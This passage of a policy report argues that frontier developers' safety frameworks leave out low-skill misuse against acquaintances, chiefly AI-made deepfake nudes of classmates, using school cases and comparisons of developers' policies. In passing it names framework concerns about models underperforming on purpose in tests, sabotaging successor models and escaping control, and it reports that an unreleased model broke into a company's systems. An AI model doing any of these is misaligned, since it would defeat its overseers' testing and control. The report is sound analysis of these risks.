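# Low-skill peer misuse as a neglected category in AI threat modeling

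## The school cases and the argument drawn from them

Low-skill peer misuse is deliberate harm to a classmate, colleague, partner or other acquaintance using an AI tool that requires no technical skill. The best-known example is a pupil making a fake nude image of another pupil from an ordinary photograph. The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish policies on the severe dangers they test for, mainly much larger harms such as help with building biological weapons. Critics can argue that these policies leave out a kind of misuse that is already hurting people, and that developers should plan and test for it.

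### Lancaster and Taichung

In 2023 and 2024, two 14-year-old boys at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, collected pictures of girls from school photos, yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime video chats, and used AI to merge them with sexual images of adults. They later admitted making about 350 images showing at least 59 girls under 18, as Scolforo reported for the Associated Press in *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* (2026). The boys knew their victims. *Lancaster County teenagers admit to using AI to create nude images* (2026) lists 48 classmates and 12 other acquaintances, a total of 60, which is one more than the 59 in the charges.

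The criminal side of the case is over. The Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024) reports that in December 2024 prosecutors announced 59 counts against each boy for sexual abuse of children and possession of child pornography. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *2 Teenagers Admit in Juvenile Court to Numerous Felonies* (2026), both boys, by then 16, admitted 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children, along with conspiracy and a misdemeanour, on 12 March 2026. The families' later civil complaint calls this a guilty plea, but the judge adjudicated the boys delinquent, the juvenile court's counterpart of a conviction. Two weeks later he ordered six months' probation, 60 hours of community service and $12,000 towards the victims' counselling, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court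 Ordered to Serve Probation*. He also told them that adults in their place would probably be on the way to state prison.

More than 100 pupils and parents came to that last hearing, which the judge had opened to the public. Girls described the shock of having to identify their own faces in pornographic pictures for detectives. They spoke of anxiety attacks, trouble with schoolwork, and the fear that the images would turn up again years later. One told the court that a defendant had offered sympathy while girls confided in him about their pain, before anyone knew he had helped make and spread the images. A stranger on the internet could have made the same pictures, but would not have had the girls' trust.

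Much else about the case is only alleged. On 15 June 2026 more than a dozen parents and their daughters sued the school and several unnamed AI companies in federal court, as Varona reported in *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* (2026). In a later version of their complaint, dated 23 November and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026), the families allege that an anonymous tip warned the school in November 2023 and that the school did little more than question the accused boy, who denied everything. They also allege that the image-making went on until at least May 2024, when a parent went to the police. In a motion to dismiss, reported in WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026), the school argued that the tip had also gone to the state Attorney General's office, which it said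 counts as law enforcement, and that it gave that office the findings of its own inquiry in December 2023.

The families also allege that the AI companies had inadequate age checks and moderation, and failed to report abuse material properly. They name these companies only as "John Doe AI Companies 1-10", because they do not yet know which image generators the boys used. Without that information, the case shows what two 14-year-olds could do with AI in 2023, but not that any leading developer could have stopped them.

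In Taichung, Taiwan, two male high-school pupils made and spread sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images made with AI) of nearly 20 female classmates, according to OECD's *High School Students Use AI Deepfake Technology* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports. The school and the authorities opened investigations, and one boy's university admission came under review. Another entry from the same day in OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* concerns a pupil in Đồng Nai, Vietnam, who made fake intimate images of a female classmate, which spread on social media after a personal quarrel. The Pulitzer Center's *Deepfake Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes a case in the Malaysian state of Johor in March and April 2025, in which similar images depicted pupils and young adults from one high school.

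### Threat models, misuse and kinds of model

A threat model is an account of who might cause harm, with what means, by what steps and to whom. The term comes from computer security, where engineers use such models to decide which attacks a system must withstand. All four parts are easy to identify in the Lancaster case. The actors are two 14-year-old boys. Their means are an AI image generator and photographs that the girls or their school had shared for ordinary reasons. The steps are to gather the photographs, generate the images and pass them on, and the targets are girls the boys knew.

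Each part of a written threat model suggests something to test. If the actor is a trained biologist, testers will ask whether a model can solve problems that stop trained biologists. For a bored teenager, the useful test is whether the product complies with a clumsy request, and after how many attempts. A developer that has only the biologist in mind may never run the second test. Frontier developers do consider unskilled people, but the "novice" in their policies is typically someone trying to build a weapon.

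Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to do harm, whereas an accident is harm by the system that nobody intended. Both have been reported in schools. Bot Mutiny also notes the allegation by four current and former pupils in Maryland that an AI security system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, leading armed police to detain them. More accurate detection would help with that sort of failure but not with the Lancaster case, where the software apparently did what its users wanted. To address misuse, the developer has to consider whether the system should comply at all, and with whom.

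Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a small number of companies build them. When such a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can refuse requests, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) and run or alter them. The developer can still choose what to leave out of the training data before release, but afterwards it cannot see what people do with their copies. A person with some skill can remove the safeguards and build a simple app that lets unskilled people use the altered model.

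Two legal and policy terms cover most of the images at issue. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual imagery of a real person made or shared without that person's consent; here it means AI-generated imagery unless stated otherwise. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of minors, and it includes AI-generated imagery where the law defines it that way. Pennsylvania law does, and prosecutors there treated the Lancaster pictures as "morphed" images, which combine an image of a child with a virtual or adult image showing nudity or sexual activity. The Lancaster pictures were therefore both NCII and CSAM, while the same picture of a 19-year-old would be NCII only. This difference can determine whether a crime has taken place. The Lancaster boys committed a felony by making the images, whereas the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it illegal to publish intimate images,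 including deepfakes, without consent.

### Five premises and a conclusion

This report assembles the following argument about threat models from research on developers' safety policies, recorded incidents and surveys, how much AI helps unskilled people, and existing safeguards. No single founding text sets it out.

1. The threat models of frontier developers leave out low-skill misuse against acquaintances.
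2. Such misuse is a large part of the harm from AI misuse that has already occurred.
3. AI makes a real difference to it: without AI there would be less of it, or it would do less damage.
4. Existing laws and safeguards leave a gap that developers could help to close.
5. Testers can usefully measure the ease of misuse, meaning how little time, money, skill and persistence an ordinary person needs to get a harmful result from a product.

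Therefore low-skill peer misuse should be a category in developers' threat models and in the evaluations, or tests, that they run on their models.

The conclusion also rests on a moral assumption that developers owe some attention to real harms they partly cause and can reduce. Few people would reject that outright, but they disagree about how much attention developers owe and whether it should come out of the same budget as work on catastrophes.

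Much also depends on what it means to "leave out" a harm. A company may forbid sexual deepfakes in its terms of use, filter for them and employ a child-safety team, and still not mention them in its frontier safety framework, the published policy by which it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Developers that write such frameworks set a severity bar, the minimum size of harm a risk must pose to be included. They can reasonably argue that a document about mass casualties would lose its focus if it had to cover every crime that a chatbot can assist, and that other teams can deal with the rest. Critics would have to show that this division of labour leaves a gap, for instance that nobody tests for peer misuse before release, or that nobody outside the company ever sees the results.

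A handful of school cases, however bad, can't establish how much of the harm from AI comes from low-skill peer misuse. The Pulitzer Center reports that deepfake nudes have targeted more than 600 students and teachers worldwide. That figure doesn't show what share of AI misuse these cases make up, or how many other victims never told anyone. The press also covers some harms more than others. A school scandal with 59 victims makes national news, while a fake image that one pupil shows to three friends probably does not. Surveys can pick up the hidden cases, though they have problems too.

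Whether AI makes a real difference depends on the baseline, meaning the tools and knowledge a person would have without it. Cruel pupils were spreading rumours and real photographs long before image generators existed, and a skilled person could already paste a face onto a naked body. Now people without that skill seem able to do it too. According to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025), realistic deepfakes took some technical skill until recently, but the technology now makes them easy. The report covered a Louisiana school where investigators found AI-generated nudes of eight girls and two adults. The case of two 14-year-old boys with 350 images fits that account but does not prove it, since nobody knows what the boys would have done without AI.

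A harder question is whether mainstream chatbots or nudification apps make the difference. Nudification apps, consumer services that turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake sexual image, existed before the big general-purpose products could edit photographs well. If a mainstream chatbot refuses a pupil who can get the same image from such an app a few minutes later, the refusal prevents little. But NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* reports that making such images became much more mainstream in 2025, as Google, OpenAI and xAI released updates.

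The plaintiffs in that lawsuit allege that a man in Wyoming used a large developer's general-purpose chatbot to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images; the victim was his stepdaughter, a woman in her 20s (Michigan Public, 2026). According to the plaintiffs' lawyer, police told her that he had picked this chatbot because it was more responsive to his requests than other models. The account is third-hand and no court has tested it. If it is right, products differ in how readily they comply, and people who want to do harm notice. It also suggests that when one company's safeguards hold, some users go to a competitor, which is an argument for common standards more than for any single developer's effort.

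The plaintiffs in that suit argue most clearly that developers could close a gap. Besides money, they want the AI companies to install better guardrails. The Lancaster families likewise ask the court to order companies they can't yet name to add safeguards against generating CSAM. Scolforo cites a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen of 46 American states with deepfake laws. But laws can mostly act only after an image exists, and their coverage is patchy. In Taiwan, the Liberty Times (自由時報) report *惡意散布》AI換臉變A片 20高中女受害* (2026) warned that someone who makes such an image and keeps it to himself may not be committing a crime.

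The Lancaster case also gives some support to the objection that schools and legislatures may achieve more for their effort than a frontier developer can, especially if the pupils never used that developer's product. According to the families, six months passed between the tip and the parent's call to the police, and the boys kept making images throughout. Prompt reporting might have spared many of the victims without any change to an AI model. Pennsylvania legislators drew a similar lesson. Their Senate Bill 1050, which had passed the state Senate and was pending in the House in March 2026, would require teachers and other mandated reporters to report such cases regardless of the offender's age. The objection does not rule out improving AI safeguards as well.

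Most evaluations of dangerous capabilities test whether a model can do something at all. Models are already known to be able to make fake nudes, so a test would have to measure effort instead, such as whether an unskilled tester gets the image on the first try or gives up after an hour. A developer could use such a score to learn that an update had made abuse easier before the public found out. But the score could become outdated with the next update, and a published ranking of products by ease of misuse would help the people it was meant to hinder choose a product.

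## Who counts as a low-skill peer

Low-skill peer misuse has two independent properties: the harmful act requires no technical skill, and the person who does it knows the victim. "Peer" is a slightly loose word here, since the two can differ in age and rank. "Low-skill" describes the act, so a software engineer who uses a nudification app on a colleague falls inside the category because his training didn't help him do it.

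| | The person knows the victim | The victim is a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| **The act demands no technical skill** | A pupil makes a fake nude of a classmate with a consumer app | A small-time scammer imitates a celebrity with ready-made voice software |
| **The act demands technical skill** | A programmer writes his own spyware to read his wife's messages | A hacker finds an unknown flaw in a company's servers and breaks in |

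The Lancaster boys belong in the top left cell. Attacks on strangers are often harder to place, because press reports rarely cover how much the offender knew. *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer* (Phillips, 2026) describes a man who used AI cloning software to trick the creators of a memecoin (a novelty cryptocurrency) out of about $260,000 with a fake endorsement deal. The software seems to have done the impersonation, though the fraud may have taken some knowledge of the trade. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a clearer case of an unskilled stranger, a beginner who breached 14 companies with AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own).

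Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) covers the same break-ins, and its headline could describe either the hacker or the agents that did the work. If the sophistication came from the agents, he may belong one row higher in the table than his results suggest.

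### Precedents in security research

"Script kiddie" is an old insult for people who run attack tools written by others but understand neither computers nor security. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, contrasts them with seven members of the hacker group L0pht who told a US Senate committee in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but whatever the seven could do depended on their skill. Script kiddies needed hardly any skill, and as their tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew.

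His general point is that computers have separated skill, what a person has learned to do, from ability, what that person can get done with the tools at hand. AI is widening the gap faster than earlier software did. He also has an explanation of why this is dangerous. Murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare, he argues, because the long training that gives them their skills also instils a moral code, while people with ability and no skill are often outsiders whom no professional norms bind. (Long training may also just put off anyone too impulsive to finish it.)

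The explanation fits strangers better than classmates, because professional codes never stopped pupils from humiliating each other. A boy who might have made a fake nude in 2015 held back partly because he didn't know how, and partly because of his school's rules and his friendships there. AI has removed only the first of these restraints.

Research on domestic abuse comes closer to the school cases. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) describes how abusers in New York City used technology against their partners. The researchers held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors and interviewed 50 professionals who work with survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. They catalogued 27 types of attack, most of which an average computer user could carry out. All the survivors were women, most had left the relationship, and the researchers recruited them through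 the city's support centres. The study is therefore better evidence of how such abuse works than of how common it is.

A "UI-bound adversary" (UI stands for user interface) gets into the victim's phone or account with a guessed, shared or extorted password and then does only what the ordinary screens and buttons allow. He doesn't exploit software flaws to gain extra privileges or use forensic tools. Defences built to keep intruders out do little against him, because he can pass the same login checks as the victim. In ITPro's *How tech traps domestic abuse victims*, Leonie Tanczer, a lecturer at University College London, applies the term to the common perpetrator.

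Like this adversary, a pupil with an image generator can do only what the product's interface offers. But he is using his own account, and the victim may not have one, so stronger passwords won't help her. Her protection depends on which requests the developer allows the product to carry out. Freed and colleagues also discuss "dual-use" applications, such as phone finders and parental controls, which have a legitimate purpose but which abusers use as spyware. A general image editor that can also make a fake nude of a classmate is dual-use. A nudification app is more like software sold openly for spying.

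Levy and Schneier (2020), in *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, widened the subject from violent partners to what they call intimate threats, in which one member of a close relationship violates another's privacy. Their examples include parents, children, paid carers, friends and roommates. They cite a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security, which together anticipated 29 kinds of attacker and 100 types of threat but almost entirely omitted domestic abusers. This oversight by security experts makes the complaint about AI threat models more plausible, though it is not evidence that AI developers have made the same omission.

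Intimate threats and peer misuse overlap, but classmates and colleagues need not be intimate, and some barely speak to each other. An invasion of privacy also usually exposes something true, whereas a deepfake invents something. A victim can change her password after a leak, but she could not have prevented a deepfake by securing her private information.

### What a peer has that a stranger lacks

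Levy and Schneier describe four common features of intimate threats: emotional motives, shared physical space, unequal power, and deep knowledge of the victim. In AI-made abuse, these features give a peer practical advantages. The peer may have photographs of the victim, her passwords, knowledge of her life, an audience that knows her, and a personal reason to hurt her.

Access to photographs is probably the peer's advantage that has shrunk most. A stranger could have found some of the pictures the Lancaster boys used, but would be unlikely to have those from FaceTime calls. Partners can have access to far more. At least 28 of the 89 participants in the New York study said abusers stole personal content from victims' devices, including intimate images.

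Someone can make a fake without the victim's password, but having the password makes the fake easier to spread. Many participants described victims who had shared their passwords as a sign of trust while the relationship was good. One survivor said that her abuser sent naked pictures of her from her own email and social media accounts. Those pictures were real, but a fake sent the same way would look as if she had shared it herself.

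A peer who knows the victim can answer security questions and also knows what would hurt. An attorney told Freed and colleagues that abusers sometimes post threats in "code language" that only the victim recognises. Moderators and detection software can easily miss these messages because they lack the shared history. Similarly, someone faking a colleague's voice knows which remark would end that colleague's career.

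The audience may matter most. Abusers in the New York study chose the victim's friends, relatives, colleagues or classmates as the audience for intimate images, the people in front of whom exposure would be most humiliating. A pupil can reach classmates by posting a fake in one group chat, while a stranger could put it on a website with a million visitors without anyone the victim knows seeing it.

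An attacker's motive affects what a safeguard has to withstand. Bellini, in a study of abusive partners, points out that designers of anti-phishing and fraud-prevention systems mostly have financially motivated adversaries in mind and can overlook an abuser's social goals. Levy and Schneier likewise doubt that attackers in close relationships weigh pros and cons calmly. Schneier remembers opening a four-digit padlock at home as a child by trying the combinations. Ten thousand possibilities might deter a burglar, but he had unlimited access and nothing better to do that day. After a refusal, a scammer can look for an easier victim, but a jealous former partner has one target and may keep trying all evening, so a test that stops after three refusals could make a product look safer than it is.

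Knowing the victim also has a drawback for the offender, because she can often guess who did it, even if she can't prove it. A counsellor in the New York study described fake profiles that "very obviously belong to the abuser" but that survivors could not link to him.

### Hard cases

In January 2024, a recording spread in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to disparage Black students and Jewish people. The principal correctly suspected the athletic director, Dazhon Darien, from the start, telling detectives that he believed Darien was responsible and that the recording was AI-generated, as WMAR reported. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, the principal had recently told Darien that the school would not renew his contract because of poor job performance. The concerns included an allegation that Darien had paid his roommate $1,900 of school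 money under the pretence that the roommate was coaching.

The clip reached an Instagram page with about 370,000 followers, according to The Banner, a Baltimore newspaper. Angry calls flooded the school, and police patrolled the principal's home after threats. Police arrested Darien that April, and authorities said the case appeared to be among the first of its kind in the country (Fortune, 2024).

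The original charges included theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to a single misdemeanour, disturbing school operations, and the judge gave him four months in jail. A defendant who enters an Alford plea does not admit guilt but acknowledges that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict, so WMAR's report that he pleaded guilty is slightly inaccurate. He received a far heavier punishment for a crime unrelated to the recording. Investigators searching his devices found evidence that he had obtained explicit images from boys aged 14 to 17. In 2026 he pleaded guilty in federal court to sexual exploitation of a child, which carries a minimum of 15 years in prison. The court sentenced him that November, according to *Ex-Pikesville athletic director at center of AI case sentenced* (Segelbaum, 2026).

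The fake recording fits the definition well. Darien knew his victim, had a grievance against him, and hurt him in front of the community they worked in. There is less evidence that Darien had little skill, but GZERO Media reported that police alleged he had looked for AI tools over the school's own internet connection, which an expert probably wouldn't do. The case also shows that peer misuse need not involve sexual images or pupils. Attackers in close relationships often have power over their victims, but Darien was his victim's subordinate.

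A teenager who breaks into a company may not count as a low-skill peer. According to IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026), a boy in Japan allegedly used the chatbot to write software for an attack on the anime company Bandai Namco Filmworks. Alyaoum24's *مراهق ياباني ينفذ هجوما سيبرانيا بمساعدة «تشات جي بي تي»* (2026) adds that police arrested him on suspicion of a 2025 attack in which his program exploited a vulnerability in the company's streaming platform. In these accounts, the chatbot helped him write software but did not break in for him, so he may have needed some skill of his own.

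This hardly matters for the definition, because neither report mentions any personal tie between the boy and the company. The beginner who breached 14 companies did use agents, but he falls outside the category for the same reason. Neither youth nor inexperience is enough to make someone a low-skill peer. Either of them would qualify if he had sent an agent into a classmate's private photo storage, with prompts just as vague.

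Suppose a jealous man asks a stranger online to make a fake nude of his former girlfriend, as people do on request forums. He supplies the photograph, the name and the motive, and he will pass the result to people she knows. The stranger supplies only the ability. Abusers found helpers before image generators existed. In the New York study, 12 participants reported that abusers had recruited third parties to harass victims. It seems right to count the former boyfriend as the peer, and the act as low-skill peer misuse if the stranger used a ready-made AI tool. If the stranger drew the picture by hand, the victim would be no better off, but no AI tool would be involved. The case is awkward for developers because the person typing the request has no tie to the victim and may be quite skilled, so a test in which the testers act as clumsy beginners would not represent him.

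A pupil who only forwards a fake nude has not misused an AI tool. He may still do much of the damage, for example if the maker showed two friends and he showed the whole year group. A threat model should therefore include forwarding among the steps that lead to harm, without counting the forwarder as a user of the AI tool. The developer of an image generator can't see a group chat, but the messaging platform and the school may be able to act. A ban on publishing such images may cover the forwarder but not the maker. Researchers also need to distinguish the two, because a survey question about whether pupils have "made or shared" a fake nude combines those who used AI with those who only forwarded an image.

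The prank is the hardest of these cases, because the definition refers to deliberate harm and a boy who makes a fake nude of a friend may sincerely say he was joking. Levy and Schneier avoid the problem by using "attacker" as security engineers do, without moral judgement. Many of the invasions they discuss are casual, and some are well meant. If peer misuse required a wish to hurt, a case could be excluded because of what a frightened 14-year-old told his head teacher.

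"Deliberate" works better as a description of the act than of the harm. A boy who deliberately makes a sexual or degrading fake of a real person without their consent counts, even if he didn't mean to hurt them. Someone who clones a voice to wish a friend happy birthday would not count, even if the friend hated it. Intent to harm can still matter a good deal to a judge, but an image generator receives much the same request whether the user is cruel or thoughtless.

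Much of the damage in these cases comes from the perpetrator's relation to the victim, and the low skill required determines how many people could cause it. Whether a case counts depends on these two properties, not on age, rank or sexual content.

The relation between user and victim matters more for how a developer tests a product than for what the product should refuse. The product can't tell whether a photo shows the user's classmate or someone he has never met, and refusing to undress any real person protects both. But a filter that worked by recognising famous faces would pass a test built on pictures of celebrities and fail to protect a girl whose photo came from a yearbook. A tester with peers in mind would use unknown faces, and would also try degrading fakes that are not sexual, such as the Pikesville recording.

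### A category that moves with the tools

The term "low-skill" may seem to describe the software more than the person. A typical 14-year-old could not have made a convincing fake nude in 2015 but could in 2023, although teenagers had not become more skilled. On this view, each improvement in the software brings new acts into the category.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a way to judge how likely people are to misuse an AI system. It distinguishes between whether the system can do the harmful thing at all, how well it does it, and whether people use it that way in practice. Goldstein and Sastry argue that the likelihood of misuse depends on both the model and the skills, resources and intentions of the people who might misuse it. Skill, as used here, likewise depends on the person, the tool and the task. Goldstein and Sastry also note that nobody can be sure in advance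 how much effort or skill it takes to draw a capability out of a model. Testers therefore have to find out for each product whether an act is low-skill.

A person's own skill still matters when the tool is good. Schneier observes that AI systems still carry out attacks better when skilled people use them, and the beginner in Fadilpašić's report got into 14 companies with the help of agents but left gaping holes in his work. Lack of skill hinders a pupil who wants a fake nude much less, because the image is all he wants from the tool and he already knows where to send it.

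The low-skill category grows as tools become easier to use. By 2018, the most technically advanced attacks in the New York study were available as ready-made tools that anyone could find online. Convincing fake images have since become just as easy to make, and break-ins seem to be getting easier too. If this continues, "low-skill" could cover nearly every harm that AI can assist with and would no longer distinguish one kind of misuse from another. Company policies that single out the "novice" have the same problem.

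It is tolerable for a threat model that acts enter this category as they become easier. Threat modelers should revise their models when attackers gain new means, so they need to know which acts have just become easy. The shift does more harm in statistics. If 100 pupils made fake nudes of classmates in 2019 and another 100 did so in 2026, and half of the first group needed real skill but none of the second group did, a count of low-skill peer misuse would double from 50 to 100 with no increase in victims. Anyone who wants to show that the problem is growing would do better to count all fakes made of acquaintances and record separately the tool used and the skill required.

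## Which harms and which actors frontier safety frameworks cover

The argument's first premise is that frontier developers leave low-skill misuse against acquaintances out of their threat models. The obvious place to check this is their frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more joined later.

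### Twelve frameworks and one exception

Twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework by December 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and first proposed policies of this kind, compared all twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table condenses METR's list of the dangers each framework covers. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

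| Developer | Dangers covered in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, automated AI research |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research |
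| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack |
| Magic | Biological weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research, self-replication |
| G42 | Biological weapons, cyberattack |
| Naver | Loss of control, misuse such as biochemical weapons |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| NVIDIA | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, persuasion and manipulation, unlawful discrimination at scale |
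| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code |

Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, and nearly all cover cyberattacks in some form. Half cover AI that automates AI research, which worries developers because models that speed up their own improvement could advance faster than people can supervise them.

The only framework that names a form of sexual abuse is from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models mostly to businesses. It lists child sexual exploitation, along with malware, under malicious use. Child sexual exploitation could cover a fake nude of a 14-year-old, but not the Pikesville recording or a fake nude of an adult colleague. METR counts nine frameworks with capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and nine with conditions for halting a release.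 Cohere's is in neither group, so it seems to contain nothing that would keep a model off the market.

NVIDIA's framework includes unlawful discrimination. Discrimination at scale consists of many separate wrongs to individuals and need not kill anyone, so a framework can evidently cover that kind of harm. Some other headings are broad enough to cover peer misuse. xAI's "malicious use", in the ordinary sense of the words, includes a boy making a fake nude of a classmate, but the examples METR gives under that heading are weapons.

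### Revisions in 2026

Several of these documents have since changed. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and Williams and Freund describe the changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version has thresholds for novel and non-novel chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and "high-stakes sabotage", in which a model with access to sensitive assets manipulates the training or deployment of its successors. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons and all mention of cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal. They suggest that the company may now think these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe, which would mean that its standard for inclusion ruled out even some kinds of weapon.

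The policy has gone through four smaller revisions. The latest, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. According to Anthropic's website (2026), the first three clarified the threshold for AI research, gave a company trust more say over external reviewers, and revised the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists similar policy changes. Anthropic has been refining its existing categories rather than adding smaller harms to them.

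OpenAI now has two frameworks. The older, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also lists five further areas for research, such as a model's ability to copy itself or to underperform on purpose in tests. The newer, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), exists to satisfy laws in California and the European Union. It covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation (election interference, for example). OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

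OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, seemed close to the framework's highest level of cyber capability. Most of the existing document dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and no new version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's reasons for the rewrite all concern stronger models: better monitoring, better alignment (making models behave as intended) and tighter security. The rewrite would be a good opportunity to reconsider which harms the framework covers, but nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI plans to do so.

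METR's comparison includes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Google DeepMind builds its framework around "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path, while xAI relies more on numerical scores. Either approach could include a category for image abuse, but METR lists none for either company.

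### The novice with a science degree

OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", though readers could take the word in these documents to mean that developers already have the bored teenager in mind. A model meets the threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives that novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The Governance Framework uses the same definition a year later.

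Anthropic's earlier threshold, in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), similarly concerned people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)", meaning degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Microsoft calls a person with a STEM education "medium-skilled". Meta writes of "small cells of low or moderate skill actors", and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, writes of an individual with only introductory biology experience. A chemistry graduate could therefore count as a beginner under one policy and as medium-skilled under another.

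These definitions suit their purpose. Someone who can't follow a laboratory protocol is unlikely to make a biological weapon even with good advice, so it makes sense to focus on people who are just short of being able to make one. Uplift trials, which compare people working with and without AI, often study that group. But nobody needs a "relevant technical background" to use AI to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image. The Lancaster boys would probably not qualify as novices in OpenAI's sense, and if they did, it would be because of an aptitude for chemistry, which has no bearing on making such images.

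Microsoft's risk scale does account for low-skilled actors. A model reaches the "high" level for CBRN weapons if it substantially helps a medium-skilled person with a known threat, and the "critical" level if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. The rating rises as the required skill falls, presumably because more people could then carry out an attack. Critics apply the same reasoning to peer misuse, but developers apply it only to harms that could kill many people.

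Some safeguard testing is moving further from the ordinary user. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of matching the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting weaknesses, at finding ways around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached the goal in October with an automated system. The work concentrated on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic said it was worried about attackers more sophisticated than those it could simulate, including state-sponsored teams. A filter that withstands such a team will generally also withstand an unskilled teenager, but only if it covers what the teenager asks for.

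Cybersecurity safeguards can also cover some peer misuse. If a jealous man asks an agent to break into his former girlfriend's photo storage, safeguards that a developer built to protect companies could stop him, because they don't depend on his motive. Work on pathogens or software flaws offers no comparable protection against image abuse.

### What the severity bar excludes

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a capability a tracked category only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. One is severity, which requires that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Checking low-skill peer misuse against all five criteria helps show why the framework does not track it.

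The risk must be *plausible*, with an identifiable path from the AI to the harm, and school cases demonstrate such a path. The risk must also be *measurable*, and testers can at least try to measure how readily a product makes a fake nude of a real person. Finally, the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*. A fake nude can humiliate its victim within minutes of reaching a group chat, and nobody can be sure of deleting every copy.

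OpenAI's *net new* criterion is harder to judge. It requires that the outcome could not have been achieved with existing tools, for instance those of 2021, "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A 14-year-old who makes hundreds of realistic fake nudes for almost nothing looks like a new threat actor working at a new cost. But cruder tools for faking nudes already existed by 2021, and a developer could argue that its model adds little to what specialised apps offer.

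The case clearly fails on severity, because of both the kind of harm and its scale. OpenAI measures severe harm in deaths, grave injuries and dollars. Fake nudes normally don't cause any of these at close to the required scale, so ten million victims might count no more than ten toward the threshold. A critic could argue that lasting psychological trauma is a grave injury, and the footnote defining severe harm leaves this unclear. If trauma does count, a few thousand badly traumatised victims could in principle meet the threshold.

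OpenAI has used the severity test to remove a category. Its first framework tracked persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, but the April 2025 version did not. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Zvi, a commentator on AI policy, quotes the company's explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*: the framework addresses a specific definition of severe harms, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". He found this unconvincing. He agreed that persuasion needs a response from society, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

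Persuasion has since returned in the Governance Framework as harmful manipulation, almost certainly because the EU's rules list it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. So a regulator can put a harm back on a developer's list, but the developer may still not set a threshold for it.

### SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

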